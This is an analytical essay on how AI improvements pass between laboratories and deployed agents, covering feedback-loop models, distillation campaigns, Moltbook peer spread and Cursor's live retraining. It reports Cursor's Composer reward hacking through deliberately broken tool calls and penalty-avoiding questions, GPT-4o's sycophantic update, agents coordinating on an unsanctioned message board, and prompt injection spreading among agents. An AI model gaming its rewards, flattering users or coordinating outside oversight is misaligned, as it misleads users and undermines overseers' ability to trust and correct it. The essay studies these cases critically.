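Global competition reaches AGI first, mainly because of its extra research effort. Without feedback, the model would take 20 years with that much effort, 24 with the closed laboratories' effort and 30 with the open ecosystem's. The open ecosystem therefore gains most from feedback, and it overtakes the others before superintelligence despite having the least research effort. The long delay holds the rival blocs back. At their starting strength of 1.15, they can multiply a small lead by at most 1.15 a year.

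The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because effort, delay and the strength of internal feedback change along with the transfers. An open network doesn't necessarily have a higher reproduction number. Two closed laboratories that each return 1.0 to themselves and 0.1 to the other have a reproduction number of 1.1, the same as the more open pair above. To test openness alone, Burtsev would have to change only the transfers.

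The paper is a preprint by a single author, and he calls all the strategic parameters illustrative. It shows that a group of developers can amplify gains even when no member does, but not whether today's developers are such a group.

### What the laboratories say about copying

Most of the public evidence on transfer concerns distillation, and most of it comes from American companies that object to having their models copied. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo on 12 February 2026 accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days after the memo, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges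 with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Although these amounts are large for a customer, they are small for a training run. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, whereas developers train large models from scratch on trillions. The copied material can't replace that initial training, but it can teach particular skills later, and Anthropic says the three companies concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which gave it a training signal as well as examples to imitate. Anthropic adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

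Copying can start very soon after a release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. If the agencies are right, Moonshot had at most 37 days to collect the data and train on it, so the data can have influenced only the last part of Kimi K3's training.

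OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes an attempt, beginning in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot, and Business Today raises the possibility that the material helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K3. The timing makes this less convincing, because the busiest reported days were 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Kimi K3's release. Material from those days could only have helped to train a later model.

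The agencies' advisory also gives inconsistent dates. It lists the models from which DeepSeek took data "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The agencies say distillation significantly shortens development but don't say by how much. China calls the allegations unfounded, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, and Moonshot has denied that it develops its models this way. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, but it hasn't published those records for others to check.

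This copying runs mainly one way, from American developers to Chinese ones. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. It notes that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If so, a copied gain can produce further gains for the developer that copied it, as it does for B in the one-way example. American laboratories' own feedback loops get stronger only if some of those gains return to them.

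A few signs suggest that improvements also pass from Chinese developers to American ones. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports a Chinese counterclaim that American companies have distilled Chinese models extensively. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as early training data. This evidence is thin, and neither claim concerns an improvement that a leading laboratory could not have made itself.

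Improvements can return to American developers more easily through open-weight models, which they can download and study. Anthropic says that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, drew on the security skills of leading American models for its open-weight GLM-5.3. A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A capability first offered through a paid service can therefore end up in a model that anyone can copy, including the company that first developed the capability, though that company gains only from whatever Zhipu added.

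Fees from customers who copy a model can help its developer buy chips. Anthropic says it has lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of its measures against distillation. The loss to its research is probably small compared with what those measures keep from rivals, but it shows that paid access can strengthen the original developer even when it gets no ideas in return.

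### What a ban in one place does to the network

On 12 October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This is the clearest published change in any of the ways improvements pass between developers, although the figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements.

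The loss of copied skills may be much smaller than the loss of data. The first thousand examples of a skill usually teach a model more than the last thousand, so a developer that collects a tenth of the data can keep more than a tenth of the benefit. It can also collect data from other models. Suppose a developer took half its data from Claude and half from other models. If Anthropic blocked 90% of the Claude data, the developer would still have 55% of its original total, or all of it if another company's model made up the difference.

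IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's measures against distillation pushed the two companies towards OpenAI's flagship model. Nobody has published technical evidence for this. If the report is true, Anthropic's defences mostly changed which model was copied, and reducing distillation would take similar defences at every leading laboratory.

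### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by about three months, and more recently by about four. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a three-month lag corresponds to 3.5 points and a four-month lag to 4.7.

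The increase from three months to four is too small to count as a trend, but it does not support the idea that faster AI development has shortened the lag. The longer lag in cybersecurity could be partly due to restricted access. Financial Express reports that the distillation attacks Anthropic detected targeted its generally available models, and developers have limited their strongest security models to approved customers.

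These lags are measured from one release to another. If a laboratory uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the open-weight model's developer is eight months behind the laboratory's own researchers.

A short lag also doesn't show how the follower caught up. The follower may have copied the leader, read the same papers or bought more chips. Followers could stay four months behind for years even in the one-way case, where leaders learn nothing from them.

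A related measure is catch-up efficiency, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an earlier model falls. If a leader first reaches some level with 10^26 operations and a follower reaches it a year later with 10^25, catch-up efficiency is tenfold a year. If the follower trained on the leader's outputs, part of that saving comes from work the leader had already done. Just Security makes this point about Chinese developers, saying their apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The US agencies similarly call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

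The feedback-loop calibration based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures combined tenfold annual progress with a fourfold uplift to get a reproduction number of 1.18. If some of that tenfold progress came from copying, the figure is weaker evidence of how fast a laboratory can find new methods at the frontier, where there is nobody to copy. An estimate of catch-up efficiency would therefore need to separate followers that used a stronger model's outputs from those that did not.

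### Secrecy and openness

A laboratory that keeps its methods secret passes fewer improvements to others. Anthropic did this when it redacted METR's report, partly to avoid helping other developers go faster. Rivals could still learn from the public version that AI can speed up research substantially, and that may be enough to make them invest more in trying to do the same.

Laboratories can also withhold whole models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have withheld its Model 2 because it worried that a release would accelerate other developers, or because the model was too specialised or too dangerous. Anthropic has not confirmed any of these explanations.

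In the model, a laboratory that keeps its improvements secret reduces its own progress. In the pair with transfers of 0.2 in each direction, an improvement of size 1 at A brings A a total of 6 and B a total of 4 over all rounds. If A passes nothing on, B gains nothing and has nothing to build on and send back, so A's total falls to 3.3. A loses almost half of its own progress, but its lead over B grows from 2 to 3.3. A laboratory would therefore choose secrecy if it cared mainly about its lead and share if it cared mainly about its own progress.

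Burtsev's open ecosystem progresses faster than closed laboratories with 20% less research effort, which is a reason for anyone who wants fast, efficient progress to favor openness. The gains are also spread across several developers instead of accumulating at one. Openness lets outsiders check important claims, too.

The same mechanism is an argument against openness for people who worry about how fast society can respond. In the simulation, 2.8 years pass between the two thresholds in the open ecosystem, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories. An evaluator who examined each developer in the open ecosystem separately would find every reproduction number below 1 and could miss the amplification. Copying can also remove safeguards. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the restrictions that keep Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks.

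Burtsev's model doesn't include safety research, which spreads through many of the same papers and conversations. If better methods for monitoring AI spread along with better methods for training it, openness could improve safety as well as speed up development. A laboratory can also share selectively. Publishing how fast its research is progressing warns outsiders and helps rivals much less than publishing its training methods would.

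There is no good evidence on the size of the transfers, which Burtsev lists among the quantities researchers still have to measure. Anthropic can count exchanges and accounts, but the matrix requires an estimate of how much these raised a rival's research productivity above what it would otherwise have been. Nobody appears to have measured this for any of the six channels. Staff moves, shared suppliers and purchased access to rivals' models have had even less attention than distillation, although purchased access may affect research most directly. The return flow from followers to leaders is the largest gap in the evidence, because the network's reproduction number depends on it.

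Researchers could use Anthropic's October safeguards to study how much distillation from Claude helped other developers. If it helped a lot, the developers that relied on it should now improve more slowly than similar developers that did not. Researchers could compare the two groups' next few models, provided they can find out who switched to GPT-6 Astra. To study purchased access, a laboratory could give some of its teams a rival's model for a few months and compare their output with that of teams using only the laboratory's own tools.

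## How a new capability spreads through connected software and agents

Most organisations that use AI rent a model from a developer rather than train one. They connect it to their own software, and some run agents that exchange messages and files with other agents. A new capability can reach these systems in two ways. In a central update, the provider replaces the model behind a service, and every product connected to the service gets the new one. In peer spread, one agent or product passes a method, a tool or a file to another, which can then pass it on.

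### A thousand connected systems

Suppose 1,000 systems could use a new method, but only one has it. Every system that has the method contacts one other system a day, chosen at random, and passes it on. If x is the share of systems with the method and c is the number of contacts a day, then:

rate of change of x = c · x · (1 − x)

The factor 1 − x accounts for contacts with systems that already have the method. Starting from one system in 1,000, the method reaches half of them in ln(999) / c days, which is 6.9 days at one contact a day and 3.5 days at two. A central update reaches all 1,000 in a single step.

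| Days after the start | Systems reached at one contact a day | Systems reached at two contacts a day | Systems reached by a central update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 288 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 129 | 957 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 523 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 14 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The time peer spread takes grows much more slowly than the number of systems. At one contact a day, reaching half of the systems takes 13.8 days when there are a million, only twice as long as when there are a thousand.

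Peer spread can still be faster than a provider's update in calendar time, because it doesn't have to wait for the next release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. If an agent finds a useful method the day after an update, peer spread could take it to nearly all 1,000 systems in two weeks, about eight weeks before the provider's next update.

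### Pinned versions, permissions and incompatible software

The calculation assumes that every system accepts what it receives, but many customers hold back central updates. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers choose when a connected application changes models. The application can switch as soon as the default version changes, switch only when its current version is retired, or never switch automatically, in which case it stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft says that keeping a fixed version, or "pinning" it, gives customers time to check that an application still behaves as expected. Microsoft supports automatic updates only for its standard type of deployment, so some customers don't have that option.

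Even customers who accept automatic updates usually wait a little for a new model version. Microsoft gives them at least two weeks' notice before making it the default, though they can test it immediately in a new deployment. Customers who pin a version can wait much longer. A guide from Private DevOps says Azure was due to retire the November 20, 2024 version of GPT-4o on October 1, 2026. A customer could therefore have kept that version for up to 22 months, while the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 26 points.

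If 600 of 1,000 systems update automatically and the other 400 update six months later on average, the average lag is 2.4 months, even though most systems have no lag. Reports that "most users have the new model" and that "users wait more than two months on average" could therefore both be true.

Small incompatibilities add to the delay. *Action Required*, a notice to customers of the software company Kore.ai, tells those moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 to replace the setting "max_tokens" with "max_completion_tokens". Each edit takes seconds, but somebody has to know about the change, make it everywhere it applies and test the result.

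Permissions probably matter more for peer spread, since accepting code or instructions from an unfamiliar agent is risky. If only 400 of the 1,000 systems accept files from others, the method can reach at most those 400. It also spreads more slowly because, from the start, six in ten contacts are with systems that ignore the files. Reaching half of the 400 takes ln(399) / 0.4 = 15 days, compared with 6.9 days to reach half of all 1,000 when every system accepts files.

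### What parameters carry and what messages carry

The two routes also tend to carry different things. A central update usually delivers new parameters, which contain everything the model learned in training. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks this gives digital minds a large advantage over biological ones. He argued this in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023) and again that autumn.

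Identical copies of a digital model can study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters. Suppose one parameter stands at 0.50 in three copies, and training on three different datasets produces changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so all three copies move to 0.52, and each now reflects data that it never processed. People can't copy the connections in one brain into another, so a student has to learn by imitating what a teacher says and does. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, says thousands of digital copies can share what they have learned by averaging. He believes this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

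MIT Sloan quotes a shorter version from Hinton: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This describes training well, but not everyday use. A copy that helps a customer solve a problem does not normally change its parameters, so the other copies do not improve until the developer collects the conversation, trains on it and distributes the result. Averaging parameters also works only between copies of the same model, because in models with different designs, parameters in the same position do unrelated jobs.

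Agents can share skills through messages and stored instructions, which work between different models and can be used immediately. One agent might send another a working script for converting old files, or a note that a certain database rejects dates in the American format. The recipient loses the skill if someone deletes the script or note, because its parameters haven't changed. A weak model may also be unable to follow instructions that a stronger one wrote.

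A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes, while a page of instructions takes up a few thousandths of a megabyte. The page can still be very useful if the recipient already has the general ability and lacks only one fact or procedure, but it can't turn a model that is bad at mathematics into one that is good at it.

Instructions and model weights can each spread either from a central provider or from person to person. For example, a provider can send new instructions to every copy of its model at once, and people can pass an open-weight model to one another.

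### Evidence from agents that talk to each other

Agents already exchange material with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated their work on an unsanctioned message board.

The best attempt to measure how capabilities spread between peer agents uses data from Moltbook, a social network on which every account belongs to an AI agent that a person has set up. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from the network's first twelve days, in January and February 2026. They searched the posts for references to 47 capabilities, which they sorted into harmless ones such as programming in Python, dual-use ones such as automated trading, and risky ones such as exploiting security flaws.

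References to the capabilities on Moltbook doubled every 11.5 to 13 hours. In the example with 1,000 systems, one contact a day gives an early doubling time of about 17 hours, so the faster doubling on Moltbook corresponds to about 1.3 to 1.4 contacts a day. At that rate, a method would reach half of the 1,000 systems in about five days.

However, the result estimates how fast agents mention capabilities, not how fast they acquire them. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that an agent that writes about a tool may be unable to use it. The network had also just opened, so references would have multiplied as new agents joined, even if no agent had learned anything from another. To check for real spread, the researchers randomly shuffled the references' timestamps 1,000 times. References to harmless and dual-use capabilities were more clustered in time than chance would produce, but references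 to risky ones were not. Even the clustering in the first two groups may have arisen because the agents' owners read the same news and gave their agents similar instructions, and a post doesn't show whether the agent or its owner had the idea.

The paper's claim that this spread resists suppression is much weaker. It relies on the basic reproduction number from epidemiology, the number of new cases that one case causes, which is unrelated to the reproduction number of a feedback loop. The researchers calculate it as 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of agents that mentioned a given capability, out of all agents that mentioned any. For dual-use capabilities, f is 71.7%, which gives 3.53. But, as the paper acknowledges, the formula gives a result above 1 whenever at least one agent mentions the capability.

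The paper then reports that even a 70% cut in transmission, combined with faster recovery, leaves the reproduction number above 1 for all three groups. But the paper also says that this number falls in proportion to transmission. A 70% cut alone would therefore lower it from 2.33 to 0.70 for harmless capabilities and from 1.26 to 0.38 for risky ones, so both would die out. The published values of 1.09 and 1.03 fit a calculation that reduces f instead of transmission, and that calculation can never give a result below 1. The Moltbook data therefore support the claim that awareness spreads fast, but they give no reason to think that moderators could not slow it.

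### Training on live use

Providers can also train a model further on users' decisions to accept or reject its output and on task failures that no test anticipated. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has the shortest published cycle of use and retraining.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it by reinforcement learning on users' choices. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

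0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model learns to show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, because the expected reward is 0.15, and to withhold one with a 10% chance, because the expected reward is −0.15.

This method requires data from the current version of the model, because users' reactions to an older version don't show how the new one behaves. Cursor therefore has to release each small update before it can calculate the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jain, most other providers released a new model only every few months.

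The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Programmers mainly benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore. If they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75.

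In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version to users. This is close to Hinton's picture, because thousands of separate sessions change the model that everyone uses later the same day.

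Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the improved version, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, published without margins of error or the number of cycles behind them. If every five-hour cycle had increased the survival rate of edits by 2.28%, that rate would have more than doubled within a week. A typical cycle must therefore add far less, so very short cycles don't imply very fast progress.

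Cursor's feedback loop isn't necessarily recursive. Users supply the signal and Cursor's engineers built the system that learns from it, so a better Composer doesn't automatically make the next update better. The loop would become recursive to the extent that the engineers use Composer to improve their training system. Still, Cursor shows that using a model can produce valuable feedback for its development within hours.

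### How far the short cycle generalises

Code editing suits this kind of training unusually well because users respond quickly, usually within an hour for Composer, and the program can record what they do. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, people will check on them only every few hours or less often, which will make feedback rarer but more informative about the whole result. Feedback comes even later in other fields. If a tax adviser learns only after a year whether the authorities accepted a return, more computing power cannot shorten that wait to five hours.

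The method also needs many users, because individual reactions are noisy. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles a million in under four minutes. A specialised hospital tool with 200 requests a day would need almost 14 years. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reconstruction of Cursor's loop, which records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. Other developers could therefore copy the technique fairly easily, but would find it harder to get enough users.

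Users' reactions can also reward the wrong thing. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot coding assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, and found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company then also began to measure how much of the suggested code people kept.

Composer found loopholes in its training, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to deliberately make broken tool calls when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when a model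 serves real users than in a simulated test, because real users are trying to get work done.

Live training has so far mostly improved how well Cursor's models fit their users. The larger improvements seem to come from other training and from the base model. Cursor credits the substantial improvement in its later Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. It built that model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, so another developer's work supplied much of its ability. Updates every few hours can refine such a model, but the evidence does not suggest that they can replace the slower work of training a better one.

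### When the update makes the model worse

Defects spread by the same route as improvements. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured agreeable answers.

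OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users who tried it liked it. That user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem. The case also weakens Cursor's argument that real users expose bad behaviour, because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain about it, whereas programmers soon notice code that doesn't work.

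OpenAI could at least reverse the update centrally, so most users had to do nothing to get the old model back. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's parameters. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

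A business that pins its version gets some protection from such mistakes but receives improvements later. When updates come faster, a provider has less time to notice a slow-acting fault before it builds the next version on the faulty one. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognise a fairly conspicuous fault, and Cursor could release nine versions of Composer in that time.

Faults that spread between peers are harder to remove because no single operator knows which systems have them. On Moltbook, 1,586 agents mentioned prompt injection, a technique for making an agent ignore its instructions. Suppose administrators delete a harmful instruction from 999 of 1,000 systems. If each system makes one contact a day, half of them will have the instruction again within a week unless the administrators also change what the systems accept.
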